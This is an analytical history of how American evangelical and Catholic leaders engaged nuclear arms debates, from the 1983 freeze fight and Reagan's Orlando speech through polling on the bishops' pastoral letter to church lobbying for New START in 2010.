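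Graham's critics focused on a call for obedience to authority that he made during his Soviet visit. He had cited scripture to support it, in a country that persecuted Christians. Edmund Robb, a Methodist evangelist, called this a mistake, and Carl Henry, the founding editor of Christianity Today, said Graham had "made himself vulnerable to being manipulated". Both belonged to the Institute on Religion and Democracy, which formed in 1981 to oppose what it saw as pro-Marxist activity in the churches. Their complaint about religious liberty was reasonable regardless of Graham's views on nuclear weapons. But many evangelicals decided that his Soviet hosts had duped him, which made it easier to dismiss his case for disarmament without answering it.

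Jerry Falwell, a Baptist television preacher who led the conservative group Moral Majority, campaigned for Reagan's policy. In March 1983 he bought full-page newspaper advertisements that called supporters of the freeze "freezeniks", "ultra libs" and "unilateral disarmers". Readers could fill in a "Peace Through Strength Ballot" of three leading questions. He suggested that defeating the freeze mattered more than abortion or school prayer, the reverse of the order proposed to Catholics in the abortion memo.

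Falwell's labels turned the freeze into a test of political identity. The label "unilateral disarmers" was wrong, because Forsberg's plan applied to both superpowers. Maar argues that Falwell was on the fringe of evangelical opinion and mentions that Falwell's church lost nearly $7 million in contributions in 1982. A poll of evangelicals from spring 1983 is better evidence than the lost contributions, because the advertisements did not appear until that year and donations can fall for many reasons.

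### How Reagan came to Orlando

The National Association of Evangelicals (NAE) had already passed a resolution on nuclear weapons at its 1982 convention. According to Christianity Today's *NAE’s Social Awareness Grows*, the resolution expressed "deep concern about the threat of a nuclear holocaust" and called for an agreement to scale down the arms race. Reagan could agree with that, since he also said he wanted reductions. The resolution left open whether the United States and the Soviet Union should stop building weapons before reducing their arsenals.

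Richard Cizik, a researcher in the association's Washington office, said many officials were relying on conservative evangelicals as "a counterweight to liberal church involvement in the nuclear freeze". Christianity Today's *Evangelicals Jump with Both Feet into Debate on Nuclear Arms* (1982) quoted him in October, a month before the bishops debated their second draft.

The association's Washington director, Robert Dugan, encouraged the idea. His letters of December 3, 1982, are in the *Evangelicals* folder of Blackwell's files at the Reagan Library. He invited Reagan to the association's convention in Orlando, Florida, and suggested national defence as a subject. He told Blackwell and Baker that such a speech could be "strategic politically". He wrote that the National Council of Churches, which represented more liberal Protestants, was already on the left and that the Catholic bishops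 were "drifting in the same direction". He added that evangelicals had not yet decided about the freeze, so they were potentially "a major bloc of support".

Dugan added that his office was "working behind the scenes" to counteract the drift towards a freeze. He said it was influencing leading evangelical journals and trying to ensure that strong conservative voices spoke at a conference on peacemaking the following May. He may have exaggerated to secure a presidential visit. In the same package, he told Reagan that the association served between 10 and 15 million people, while Christianity Today put its membership at 3.5 million. Even so, as an officer of the association, he had privately offered the White House help against the freeze, and the association would soon present itself as neutral.

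Some of Reagan's staff wanted a different speech. On February 18, 1983, Blackwell and Dee Jepsen, who also worked on relations with religious groups, sent Cavaney two pages of suggestions on school prayer, abortion and the killing of disabled infants, but none on nuclear weapons. They advised broadening abortion into a question about the value of human life, partly because this would "place our opponents on the defensive".

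### The "evil empire" speech

Reagan gave his "Evil Empire" speech (Reagan, 1983) on March 8, 1983, while the bishops were still revising their letter and the House of Representatives was taking up a freeze resolution. He began with contraceptives for teenagers, school prayer and abortion, and left the freeze until his final point.

Reagan argued on practical grounds that a freeze would reward the Soviet Union for its military build-up, prevent the United States from modernising its ageing forces and remove any Soviet incentive to negotiate reductions. He also said the proposed freeze would be virtually impossible to verify.

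Reagan's religious case was more ambitious. He said scripture required Christians to oppose sin and evil, and he called the Soviet leaders "the focus of evil in the modern world". He warned the audience against "the temptation of pride", which he described as declaring themselves above the conflict and holding both sides equally at fault. Ten months earlier, Graham had told his Moscow audience that no nation was free of blame. Reagan did not name Graham or the Catholic bishops, but anyone who had followed the debate could tell he meant them.

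This did not answer the bishops' main argument. The rule against killing civilians binds a good government as much as a bad one, so the bishops did not need to believe that the two superpowers were morally equal. Reagan also told a story about a young father who would rather see his daughters die believing in God than grow up under communism. The father's statement of faith moved the crowd that first heard it, but it has a serious flaw as an argument about nuclear policy, because a nuclear war would also kill millions of people who had made no such choice, including the Soviet citizens for whose salvation Reagan asked his audience to pray.

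The NAE had no teaching authority with which to back Reagan's speech, although the speech is often read as one religious authority's reply to another, and Dugan's letters support that reading. Reagan supplied the theology himself, drawing on Isaiah and the Christian writer C. S. Lewis, and asked his listeners to "speak out" as individuals. The association gave him a sympathetic religious audience and a setting in which a president could talk about sin.

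In Christianity Today's *Hot Words in the Cold War*, the political scientist Paul Kengor argued that Reagan's main purpose was to condemn the Soviet system and to reject the idea that both countries were equally responsible for the Cold War. That is compatible with a campaign against the freeze, since people who see the Soviet Union as uniquely evil will be slower to trust it with an agreement. Kengor also recorded that a hostile New Republic editorial, "Reverend Reagan", objected that the president's job was to protect bodies, not to save souls. Conservatives had been telling the bishops roughly the reverse, that their job was to save souls and leave defense to the government.

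### Neutrality in the hall

Applause interrupted Reagan about 18 times. Arthur Gay, the association's president, sat on the stage but did not applaud the remarks about the freeze. Christianity Today reported that he meant to signal neutrality. Gay estimated that at least a quarter of the members were pacifists or "nuclear pacifists", who accept some wars but not nuclear ones. The association's member churches included Mennonites and Brethren, who had rejected war for centuries. Even if the figure were 10%, Gay said, the association would have no right to silence them.

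The organisers had less control over how the event looked. Reagan left to "Onward Christian Soldiers" because his aides had insisted on it, although the organisers worried that the hymn would reinforce a militant stereotype. The next morning the story led the front page of the New York Times. Readers could learn from the coverage that the president had asked evangelicals to oppose the freeze, but Gay's stillness was much harder to convey.

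The association also arranged a debate at the convention. Harold O. J. Brown, of Trinity Evangelical Divinity School, defended deterrence, arguing that a credible threat would keep anyone from using the weapons. He feared that a freeze might bind only the United States and so dismantle its defences. He respected the consistency of people who opposed all wars, but he thought nuclear pacifists based their position on fear of the consequences. That criticism is hasty, because the just war rule of proportionality also requires weighing consequences.

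Ronald Sider taught at Eastern Baptist Theological Seminary and led Evangelicals for Social Action. He argued that threatening to use nuclear weapons was as immoral as using them, and that a nuclear war would be too destructive for just war theory to justify. His position was stricter than the Catholic bishops' and avoided the difficulty they had in justifying nuclear threats, but it left him needing a non-nuclear way to defend the country.

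### The conference in Pasadena

At "The Church and Peacemaking in the Nuclear Age", held in Pasadena, California, from May 25 to 28, 1983, Sider proposed spending the money for nuclear arms on training Americans in nonviolent resistance. He thought the Soviet Union would almost certainly invade a disarmed United States and that thousands would suffer torture and death, but he believed Christians should accept these consequences. John Stott, a British Bible scholar, defended the state's right to use force against evil. Senator William Armstrong, a Colorado Republican, favoured a satellite defence system over the threat of retaliation. Reagan had proposed a missile shield two weeks after his Orlando speech. If it worked, the shield would answer the moral objection to deterrence more directly than that speech had.

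The organisers wanted an open discussion. Their sponsors included Reagan's home congregation, Bel Air Presbyterian Church, and Dugan and Sider sat on the executive committee. On May 4, the day after the Catholic bishops approved their letter, the organisers invited Blackwell and assured him that, unlike the bishops' meeting, the conference would issue no joint statement. The invitation is in the Reagan Library's *Nuclear Freeze* folder.

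Many conservatives distrusted the event anyway. Christianity Today's *Falwell Wants Southern Baptists to Sever Their Liberal Schools* included a report on the preparations, in which an official of the National Christian Action Coalition said it would be "a waste of time just to hold a discussion". Brown, Henry and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff declined to speak. Brown said he was concerned the meeting might lean left, while the organisers blamed most refusals on scheduling. Graham also declined, so declining did not always signal support for Reagan.

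Christianity Today's *Is Road to Peace Paved with Might or with Meekness* found that the conference did favour pacifism, partly because sceptics had stayed away. "It's our own fault that we're underrepresented," said Robb, who had come to argue for military strength. This was a small case of partisan coding, in which people avoided a meeting because they expected it to belong to the other side, and their absence helped make it so. About 1,400 people attended. Maar puts attendance at more than 2,000, but that matches the number the organisers had hoped for.

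### What evangelicals told Gallup

Dugan's office realised that nobody had good data on what ordinary evangelicals thought, so it commissioned a Gallup poll. Interviewers questioned 1,540 adults in person in mid-May 1983. Gallup counted people as evangelical if they said they were born again, believed the Bible was God's inspired word and had urged others to believe in Christ. They made up 17% of the sample, or about 260 people, which implies a margin of error of roughly 6 percentage points for this group.

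The question asked about an agreement between the two superpowers for "an immediate, verifiable freeze on the testing, production, and deployment of nuclear weapons". Evangelicals favoured it by 60% to 18%, a ratio of more than 3 to 1. Christianity Today's *Evangelicals Are of Two Minds on Nuclear Weapons Issues* published these results and several that complicate them:

| Answer | Evangelicals | Comparison group |
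|---|---|---|
| Favour a verifiable freeze by both countries | 60% | 75% of non-evangelicals |
| Oppose it | 18% | 16% of non-evangelicals |
| No opinion on it | 22% | 9% of non-evangelicals |
| Favour a freeze by the United States alone | 15% | 22% of the public |
| Approve of Reagan's handling of nuclear arms | 41% | 43% of the public |
| Disapprove of his handling | 26% | 34% of the public |

Evangelicals were less likely than other Americans to support the freeze, mainly because more of them had no opinion. They were hardly more likely to oppose it. Two months after Reagan told evangelical leaders that the freeze was a fraud, most evangelicals liked the idea, but without an earlier poll nobody can tell whether he had changed any minds.

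The word "verifiable" matters because Reagan objected that nobody could verify a freeze, and 76% of the evangelicals doubted that the Soviet Union would allow inspectors to check its weapons. Jim Bell, who analysed the poll for the association, concluded that people were endorsing something they would welcome but did not expect. More than half of the evangelicals thought American nuclear inferiority carried a greater risk of war than a continued build-up. The magazine's statement that "most" approved of Reagan's policies is also too strong, since 41% is a majority only if one excludes the third who had no opinion.

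A later survey found the same mixture of views. The political analyst Stuart Rothenberg called evangelicals "cross-pressured" because they tended to support both a freeze and higher defence spending, according to Christianity Today's *A Study Finds No Connection between Christian Beliefs and Political Party Affiliation* (1984). They preferred Reagan to Walter Mondale by 47% to 32%, yet Rothenberg described them as "a swing constituency with a Democratic bias". Neither survey was limited to white evangelicals (26% of Gallup's evangelicals were not white), so these figures are a poor guide to today's heavily Republican white evangelicals. But the figures show that in the early 1980s a preacher could have argued for a verified freeze without contradicting most of his audience.

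### What neutrality kept and what it cost

By staying neutral, the NAE kept its pacifist churches, its access to the White House, and the goodwill of both debaters in Orlando, who welcomed the forum. Brown praised the NAE for not letting either side stampede it. When well-known evangelicals urged the association to withdraw from Pasadena, Dugan refused and insisted that Christians should discuss the issue. Thomas Zimmerman, who led the largest member denomination, the Assemblies of God, gave another reason for caution when he told Christianity Today that his church had not grown by taking up divisive issues and that its members cared most about evangelism.

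Sider thought this gave up too much, because the most prominent evangelical organisation in the country would "stay neutral on our most important societal issue". He wanted it to spend several years working out a position as sophisticated as that of the Catholic bishops. That might have split the membership, and a resolution would have bound nobody. But it would have given the many evangelicals without an opinion some reasoning to accept or reject.

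Neutrality also favoured the policy already in place. Reagan needed the association only to stay out of the Catholic bishops' call for a halt, not to endorse his missiles, and he could speak to its members himself. After the association's Gallup poll, Dugan said that the "mixed results" made a position on the freeze unlikely. The evangelicals polled were divided on Reagan and on Soviet intentions, but most thought a verified freeze was desirable. The association could have supported one on the condition that inspectors could check it.

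The association publicly promised to hear both sides, but in private letters Dugan, its Washington director, was telling the White House that he was working against one of them. This makes the association's neutrality harder to admire, and Sider's supporters would have had good reason to object if they had known.

In another poll, the association found that few evangelical churches offered any forum for discussing war and peace. It later planned a Peace, Freedom, and Security Studies Program to help congregations find speakers and materials. The program would not advocate any policy, according to Christianity Today's *A New Program Will Help Churches Study War and Peace*.

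## Did the bishops' letter change what Catholics thought?

American Catholics turned against military spending in the year after the bishops published their letter. The change was sharp but brief, and strongest among the Catholics closest to the Church. It was probably smaller than the first report suggested. Most Catholics already favoured a nuclear freeze, so the bishops had fewer minds to change on that issue.

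### A jump in one year

In December 1984 the National Catholic Reporter ran *Bishops' Peace Pastoral Blew It*, in which Bobbett (1984), a reader from Las Vegas, argued that the bishops should never have published the letter. Four months later the newspaper ran *Why the Peace Pastoral Did Not Bomb* by Andrew Greeley, a priest and sociologist who thought the polls showed that the letter was a remarkable success.

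Greeley's evidence came from the General Social Survey, for which NORC, a research centre at the University of Chicago, interviewed about 1,500 American adults in most years. Interviewers asked whether the country was spending too much, too little or about the right amount on "the military, armaments and defense". The share of Catholics answering "too much" rose by about 20 percentage points between 1983 and 1984.

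Opinion among Americans in general changed much less. *Americans View The Military* (Davis and Sheatsley, 1985) put the national share answering "too much" at 32% in 1982, 34% in 1983 and 38% in 1984. Roughly a quarter of the people in the survey were Catholic, so a 20-point rise among Catholics alone would have added about 5 points to the national figure. The actual increase was 4 points, which suggests little or no rise among Protestants and everyone else. This strengthens Greeley's case, because Protestants had the same year of news about missiles, budgets and the Soviet Union.

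In *Religious Elites and Public Opinion*, the political scientist Kenneth Wald re-examined the data and agreed that Catholic opinion had shifted. He also checked whether Catholics had simply become more liberal about public spending in general, but their answers on domestic programmes hardly changed.

Wald found that the Catholics with the strongest ties to the Church were the most receptive. Earlier studies, with one exception, had found that devout Catholics were more nationalistic than lukewarm ones. Catholics made up only 1% of American conscientious objectors in the two world wars, although Catholicism was the country's largest denomination. A general worry about the budget would not explain why the most devout Catholics were now the most willing to oppose military spending, so this is probably the best evidence that the letter contributed to the shift.

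The effect did not last. Wald called it "sharp but short-lived" and cited a 1985 Gallup poll in which Catholics were 5 points more likely than Protestants to say the country spent too much on defence. The gap had been about that size before the letter.

### Problems with the evidence

The survey question was about military spending, but the bishops had written mainly about nuclear weapons. Wald acknowledged the mismatch but thought the question was close enough, since it covered nuclear weapons and the bishops had condemned the cost of the arms race in general. But the bishops had also admitted that stronger conventional forces might be worth paying for if they made nuclear war less likely. A Catholic who accepted the whole letter could therefore have told an interviewer that spending was about right.

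Other people could answer "too much" without a moral objection to weapons. Davis and Sheatsley thought the national trend reflected worry about the federal deficit and spending priorities, and saw no broad swing towards pacifism. Between 1983 and 1984, the share of Americans with a great deal of confidence in military leaders rose from 30% to 37%.

The survey's designers also tested three wordings of the question in 1984. About a third of respondents heard the old question, a third heard one about "national defense", and the rest heard one about "strengthening national defense". Greeley used only the answers to the old question. Wald found that the "national defense" version produced the same overall split as the old one, so he combined the answers to those two and dropped the "strengthening" version.

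Henry Kenski and William Lockwood, who also analysed the 1984 data, found a significant difference between Catholics and Protestants only on the old wording. They concluded that the two groups had much the same opinion of defence spending and that the question had produced the gap. Wald replied that the old question was better than the others because it was more precise. That is plausible, since "armaments" brings weapons to mind while "national defense" sounds like protecting one's home. But he treated the two wordings as interchangeable in his own figures, which seems somewhat inconsistent with his reply.

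Small samples make this dispute hard to settle. A third of the 1984 sample is about 490 people, of whom about 120 would have been Catholic. The margin of error is about 9 points for a group that size and about 10 points for the change since 1983. The 20-point rise Greeley reported is too large to dismiss as chance, but the true rise could have been anywhere between 10 and 30 points. Kenski and Lockwood could also easily have missed a real gap of 10 points on either of the new wordings.

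The timing of the 1983 survey also complicates the comparison. NORC carried it out in February, three months before the bishops approved the final text and three months after their televised debate on the second draft. According to Dissent's *The Bishops and the Bomb*, nobody knew how much that draft had influenced the state votes on a freeze in November 1982. If the publicity had already changed some Catholics' minds by February, the 1983 figure is too high to serve as a "before" measurement, and the comparison understates the bishops' total effect. But the biggest change came after the period when the letter was most obviously in the news, which also needs explaining.

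Finally, the survey drew a new sample each year, so it could not show whether any particular Catholic had changed her mind. The unusually high reading in 1984, followed by a normal one, could mean that opinion rose and fell or that the 1984 sample happened to include some unusually dovish Catholics. Wald's finding about devout Catholics makes chance a less likely explanation but does not rule it out. Schonfeld and Winter-Levy (2020), in *Factual or Moral Persuasion in the United States*, had a better design for studying a later papal encyclical because they used surveys that interviewed the same people more than once.

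The 20-point figure is also an average for all Catholics, so it cannot show whether Republican Catholics moved towards the bishops or Democratic Catholics accounted for most of the rise.

### Catholics who already agreed

Most Catholics wanted a nuclear freeze before the bishops finished their letter. In Gallup's surveys between 1982 and 1984, support among Catholics ranged from 70% to 84%, according to Jim Castelli, a journalist who wrote a history of the letter. U.S. Catholic's *Bombs away* (1988) quoted him saying that bishops "very often take positions that agree with the majority of American Catholics". The magazine concluded that Catholics had widely accepted the letter because it matched what they already thought.

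Castelli still believed the letter had made a difference. He pointed to a 1983 University of Notre Dame study, done when publicity was at its height, in which 92% of Catholics supported a freeze by both superpowers. He attributed the gap between that figure and Gallup's to the letter. But the Notre Dame researchers were studying parish life and surveyed active parishioners, while Gallup polled Catholics in general. Active parishioners may already have been more supportive of a freeze, or they may have heard more about the letter. Telling these explanations apart would require an earlier survey of the same kind of people.

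Support for a freeze extended to other groups, though Castelli said Gallup consistently found more support among Catholics than in any other religious group. Gallup's May 1983 poll for the National Association of Evangelicals found that 75% of all non-evangelicals favoured a verifiable freeze.

Opinion on military spending had more room to change. Only about a third of Americans thought the country spent too much on the military in 1983, so many people who supported a freeze evidently did not object to the budget. A Catholic could want both superpowers to stop building missiles and still think the United States should pay for its own until they agreed to stop. If the bishops persuaded such people that the arms race was also wasteful or unjust to the poor, their answers to the survey's spending question would have changed even though their view of the freeze had not.

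The 1988 article in U.S. Catholic also described a survey of the magazine's readers. Of those who responded, 80% wanted the bishops to maintain or strengthen their stand against nuclear weapons, and 82% thought it morally wrong to launch them. Only 20% favoured unilateral disarmament, which the bishops had not asked for either. People who subscribe to a Catholic magazine and answer its questionnaire are not typical Catholics, but they are the sort of people Wald found most receptive.

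### What reached the parishes

While the bishops were still drafting the letter, the Harvard political scientist Stanley Hoffmann told Time that its influence would depend partly on what they did with it afterwards. He said its long-term effect would be minimal if it was "stuck in a file cabinet some place".

Only about one Catholic in three had heard of the letter by 1987, and in the diocese of Richmond 10% of parishioners had learned of it from the pulpit. By 1989, 28% of Catholics had heard their pastor speak about nuclear disarmament, the lowest figure for any of the six political issues in that survey and almost the same as among Protestants. An official whom Wald cited said the bishops' conference had acted only as a clearing house for information and had provided no programmes or guidelines for discussing the letter. Three years after publication, nobody at the conference knew of any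 survey of the letter's effect.

Priests may have had good reasons to stay quiet. A pastor with both defence workers and peace activists in his parish could expect complaints whatever he said, and the bishops had told Catholics they could disagree with much of the letter. Priests were no more outspoken in the later debate about war in Iraq, which Church leaders opposed. The Pew Research Center found that 14% of white Catholic churchgoers had heard their priest oppose that war.

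These figures make a 20-point shift hard to explain. If one-third of Catholics knew of the letter and nobody else changed their minds, the share of that third who thought spending was too high would have had to rise by 60 points to produce the overall shift. If their share was about 34% in 1983, as in the country as a whole, it would have had to reach about 94% a year later, which is a larger change than almost any political message produces.

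The required shift is smaller if more Catholics knew of the letter or if the true rise was at the bottom of its margin of error:

| Catholics who knew of the letter | Shift they needed for a 20-point rise overall | Shift they needed for a 10-point rise overall |
|---|---|---|
| One-third | 60 points | 30 points |
| Half | 40 points | 20 points |
| Three-quarters | 27 points | 13 points |

The one-third figure comes from 1987, but the rise had happened by February 1984, only nine months after the bishops' vote. More Catholics probably knew of the letter then and later forgot it. The 1987 figure is also based on people who volunteered that they were familiar with the document, and someone might well remember that the bishops had opposed the arms race without recognising the letter's title.

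The main objection to the arithmetic is that the message could have spread indirectly. Wald suggested that Catholics might have absorbed the bishops' ideas without knowing where they came from. If so, the letter could have influenced even people who rejected the idea of bishops giving political advice. A woman who never saw the letter might have discussed it with a sister who had read about it in the diocesan newspaper.

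Conservative criticism of how Catholics taught the letter provides some evidence of such routes. Crisis Magazine's *Betraying the Bishops* complained that people in Catholic education and diocesan "peace and justice" organisations were teaching it in an "inaccurate, biased, and selective manner". The Heritage Foundation's *Catholic Bishops and Strategic Defense* reported that in 1988 the bishops repeated that Catholics should teach the letter in full. Even if the critics exaggerated the bias, their complaints indicate that the letter was being taught. But the General Social Survey covered only adults and left out students in college dormitories. Lessons in Catholic schools could have affected its results only if children passed them on to their parents.

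If the letter's message spread indirectly, there must also be a reason why Catholics changed their views and Protestants did not. Both groups watched the same television news and read the same newspapers, so news coverage should have reached both. The message must either have spread through Catholic channels, such as schools, diocesan papers and friends from church, or have meant more to Catholics because it came from their bishops.

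### Did it help to name the bishops?

Researchers in the 1980s tested whether the bishops' name made their message more persuasive. Tamney and Johnson (1985), in *Christianity and the Nuclear Issue*, surveyed residents of the Muncie, Indiana, area. They expected Catholic leaders' statements to make Catholics favour a freeze more than Protestants did. In 1987, Bruce McKeown and James Carlson published an experiment on the influence of religious leaders, the earliest experimental study of religion and politics that Sarkar and Coppock (2026) could find. Wald noted that in both studies the bishops' name seemed neither to help nor to hurt the message.

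The bishops' name did not put people off on average, even though Republicans had called them naive, political and worse. That is partly good news for bishops worried about being seen as partisan. But their name did not attract people either, so the bishops might have done as well by publishing the same arguments anonymously. An average effect of zero could also hide opposite reactions among Democrats and Republicans.

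The lack of an effect is less surprising given that many Catholics disagreed with their bishops on other subjects. Time cited surveys in which 77% of Catholics thought the law should permit abortion when the mother's life was in danger, although the bishops taught that nothing could justify it. People who disagreed with the bishops about abortion were unlikely to defer to them on nuclear weapons, where the bishops themselves allowed disagreement.

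Devout Catholics may have shifted the most because they were better informed about the bishops' arguments, which they had more chances to come across at Mass and in Church newspapers. Or the bishops' authority may have mattered to devout Catholics but made too little difference to everyone else to show up in a small study. Either explanation fits a rise that was closer to 10 points than to 20, was concentrated among people with close ties to the Church, and faded once the letter was no longer news.

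### The 1984 election

Weigel (1987) pointed out in *A Long March* that Reagan carried 49 states eighteen months after the bishops approved the letter. Most Catholic voters chose him, so the argument about nuclear weapons that had worried the White House did not lose him enough of their votes to matter.

This does not mean that Catholics had rejected the bishops' position. If 70% of Catholic voters wanted a freeze, the lowest figure in Gallup's surveys, and just over half voted for Reagan, then at least 20% did both, or about two-fifths of his Catholic supporters. If 84% wanted a freeze, the minimum rises to about two-thirds of his Catholic supporters. Both estimates assume that Catholic voters held much the same views as the Catholics Gallup polled.

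A vote reflects a person's opinions on many issues at once. A Catholic who had come to think the arms race was wrong could still vote for Reagan because he opposed abortion, because the economy was growing, or because she did not trust Walter Mondale, his Democratic opponent. She might also have believed Reagan when he said he wanted arms reductions too. The letter could even have lost Reagan some Catholic votes without anyone noticing. He was gaining support across the country, and might have gained slightly more among Catholics if the letter had not been published. To detect such a loss, a researcher would need to know how the same Catholics had intended to vote before they heard of the letter.

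## Did churches keep nuclear restraint above party after 1983?

The churches' clearest cross-party success on nuclear weapons after 1983 came in 2010, when 13 Republican senators voted for an arms treaty that Catholic bishops and evangelical leaders supported. Military leaders, former Republican officials and a promise of new spending probably influenced more of those votes than the churches did. Churches that rejected nuclear deterrence altogether found few allies among the leaders of either party.

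### The Methodist letter and the Catholic review

In April 1986 the bishops of the United Methodist Church, the second-largest Protestant denomination in the country, adopted a pastoral letter called "In Defense of Creation". The Catholic bishops had accepted deterrence in 1983 on condition that it led to disarmament, but the Methodists wrote that it "cannot receive the church's blessing". The Los Angeles Times' *Methodist Bishops’ Nuclear Denunciation Goes Beyond Stand of Catholics* reports that they argued in a draft that the constant build-up had undermined even a temporary case for deterrence. In the same draft they condemned the MX, Trident and Pershing II missiles by name, along with their Soviet counterparts, and called for a ban on all space weapons, including defensive ones. They also wrote that the country was buying arms with "food stamps, welfare checks, rent subsidies", much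 the same complaint that Democrats were making about Reagan's budgets.

Nearly all of the 400 United Methodist churches in Southern California and Hawaii planned to have the Methodist bishops' letter read aloud at services, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Methodist Bishops’ Letter on Peace Will Be Read at Services on Sunday*. This did not guarantee lasting interest. In the Political Theology Network's *On the 25th Anniversary*, a Catholic theologian described visiting a Methodist congregation in Des Moines where older members remembered the letter but knew of no significant follow-up.

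C. P. Minnick, a bishop who helped lead the project, said the documents were not meant to express a consensus of the church, so a senator had no reason to think that ten million Methodists agreed with them. According to the Ethics and Public Policy Center's *The Hauerwas Theses*, even Stanley Hauerwas, a pacifist theologian, rejected the letter. *The Hauerwas Theses* singles out the bishops' claim that Christians must go beyond both pacifism and just war reasoning.

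Presbyterians had a similar fight. Their national assembly had endorsed the freeze in 1981, and a church council later published a study on whether Christians were now called to "resistance". The Presbyterian Historical Society's *The nuclear freeze* describes how conservative members who opposed the church's position formed their own organisation, Presbyterians for Democracy and Religious Freedom, in 1986 and published a Christian case for deterrence.

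The Catholic bishops reviewed their position in June 1988 and kept their conditional acceptance of deterrence. Most of the controversy concerned the Strategic Defense Initiative, Reagan's proposed missile shield. The bishops agreed that its aim fit the just war tradition, since a shield would protect civilians instead of threatening them. But they thought deploying it would damage arms control, provoke the Soviet Union into building more missiles, make a first strike more tempting in a crisis and use up money the poor needed. They supported research within an existing treaty and opposed deployment, which they called a prudential judgment. Their draft had described the programme as "morally deficient", but Bernardin softened the phrase after O'Connor objected.

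Joseph Ryan, the archbishop for the armed forces, wanted the whole section on missile defence rewritten. He said it relied on disputed facts and "an obviously politicized scientific report". He also argued that if the United States had adopted a freeze, the superpowers would never have signed their 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. The bishops ruled his remarks out of order. Gary Bullert, who recounted the episode for the Heritage Foundation, accused the bishops of a "hard-line leftist political agenda".

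Bullert's own account makes that charge look exaggerated. Pax Christi, whose members included more than sixty bishops, attacked the review from the left because it did not condemn deterrence. Bullert's criticism about expertise was stronger. The bishops said they were not technical experts, yet they used contested forecasts to oppose a system that might have answered their objection to threatening civilians.

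Another conservative critic, writing in Crisis Magazine about a decade after the 1983 letter, thought the accusation of "politicizing" was true only in the narrow sense that Catholic activists had used the letter against Reagan. The critic mainly objected that the bishops had worried about the weapons and neglected the nature of the Soviet government. In the critic's view, the revolutions of 1989 and 1991 did more to reduce the danger than the kind of arms control the bishops favoured.

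### Churches and the New START treaty

In April 2010 Barack Obama and the Russian president, Dmitry Medvedev, signed New START. It limited each country to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads and restored inspections, which had lapsed the previous December. Ratification required two-thirds of the senators voting, so Obama needed Republican votes.

The Catholic bishops lobbied hard for the New START treaty. America's *Catholic Support Pushes Nuclear Arms Pact* reports that thirty of them contacted senators during 2010, far more than on most issues other than abortion, same-sex marriage and health care. In September, Bishop Howard Hubbard, who chaired the bishops' committee on international justice and peace, thanked 14 senators for supporting the treaty in committee. Three of them were Republicans: Richard Lugar, Bob Corker and Johnny Isakson (Hubbard 2010, *Letter to Senators from Bishop Hubbard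 Regarding Support for New START Treaty*).

Hubbard's November letter to the whole Senate, the USCCB's *Letter to U.S. Senate Urging Ratification of New START Treaty* (2010), was far more cautious than the 1983 pastoral. He called the treaty "a modest step" and pointed to military experts and leaders of both parties who supported it. He also repeated their assurance that planned spending would keep the American deterrent "safe and reliable". A senator could agree with all of this without doubting deterrence.

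Evangelical leaders also supported the treaty. On December 7 Leith Anderson, president of the National Association of Evangelicals, joined Hubbard on a conference call for reporters and urged senators to "set aside any partisan consideration" (National Association of Evangelicals, *Evangelicals, Catholic Bishops Call for Action on New START*). The Two Futures Project, an evangelical group that wanted to abolish nuclear weapons, sponsored the call. Its leader, Tyler Wigg-Stevenson, had already written an article asking Tennessee readers to urge Corker to lead his fellow Republicans. He described the treaty as "a conservative and modest reduction" (Wigg-Stevenson, 2010).

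The National Association of Evangelicals refused to take a side on the freeze in 1983, though most ordinary evangelicals already favoured a verifiable one. Its leaders later moved closer to that view, so Religion News Service overstated the change among believers when it called the new evangelical interest in disarmament "a dramatic about-face". Baptist News Global noted that the Southern Baptist Convention had also passed resolutions for multilateral disarmament in 1978, 1979, 1982 and 1983.

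On December 22 the Senate approved the treaty by 71 votes to 26. The roll call in the Congressional Record (2010) shows that 13 of the 39 Republicans who voted were in favor, against the wishes of their leaders, Mitch McConnell and Jon Kyl. If seven of the 13 had voted no, the treaty would have failed.

### Why 13 Republicans voted yes

People who had worked on the treaty told Catholic reporters that Catholics had played a major role in its ratification. Many of them had lobbied for it, so they had reason to think well of the effort. Two White House officials were more restrained, telling America magazine that they had taken religious views "into account" when planning how to approach undecided senators. This suggests that the White House listened to the churches, but it does not show that the churches changed any senator's vote.

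The roll call gives some reason for doubt. In Georgia, Isakson voted yes and his fellow Republican Saxby Chambliss voted no. Mississippi's two Republican senators also split, as did Utah's. Each pair represented the same voters and churches, so pressure from congregations at home cannot fully explain the votes. But a bishop may have telephoned only one senator in a pair, so a better comparison would need a list of whom the thirty bishops contacted and when.

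Republicans also heard from people with more authority on missiles than the churches. According to Brookings' *Senate Ratifies New START*, the military leadership and "virtually every former Republican secretary of state, secretary of defense and national security advisor" supported the treaty. Inter Press Service listed Henry Kissinger, George Shultz, James Baker, Colin Powell, Condoleezza Rice and former president George H. W. Bush among the supporters. In a speech shortly before the vote, one senator said it would be extraordinary to reject "a carefully-reasoned military consensus".

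Republicans also received concessions. The Washington Times (2010) reported that Kyl had won a commitment of $85 billion over ten years for nuclear weapons and the laboratories that maintain them, and that Obama had promised in writing to build all four planned phases of a missile defence system. Kyl voted against the treaty anyway. John Kerry, who managed it in the Senate, secured the last Republican votes by accepting two amendments, according to The Hill's *Senate ratifies long-stalled nuclear arms treaty with strong bipartisan support*.

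The timing fits these explanations better than a religious one. The bishops had supported the treaty since April, but two days before the vote only a handful of Republican senators had declared their support. According to the Arms Control Association's *Senate Approves New START*, Defense Secretary Robert Gates endorsed holding the vote that week on the morning of December 21. Senator Lamar Alexander then announced his support, and five more Republicans quickly followed. The churches might still have made these senators more willing to listen beforehand.

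Jeong (2020), in *Public Opinion and Senate Treaty Ratification*, compared the votes with senators' ideology and with estimated public opinion in each state. Ideology was the best predictor, with conservative senators less likely to support the treaty. Jeong did not test the effect of religious lobbying. A majority in every state was estimated to support the treaty, and support was lowest in Arkansas and Oklahoma, at about 57%. Among Republican voters, support was 59% in November and 50% in December, after Kyl had come out against a vote that year, but the drop was small enough to be chance. The treaty had not become a purely Democratic cause among voters, so a Republican senator who voted for it took less of a risk than the fight in Washington suggests.

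Most plausibly, the generals and former officials reassured Republicans that the treaty was safe, while the churches added a moral reason to support it. Hubbard's letter combined both arguments by citing military opinion, so it is nearly impossible to separate the bishops' influence from that of the people they cited.

The evangelical association went a little further in October 2011, when its board approved a resolution asking for verifiable reductions by all nuclear powers and for ratification of the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, which the Senate had rejected in 1999. Anderson said that nuclear weapons did not deter the "rogue nations and terrorist groups" of the post-Cold War period, according to Christianity Today's *National Association of Evangelicals Calls for Nuclear Cutbacks* (2011). The board wanted deterrence re-examined but did not call for unilateral disarmament. The Senate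 did not vote on the test ban again.

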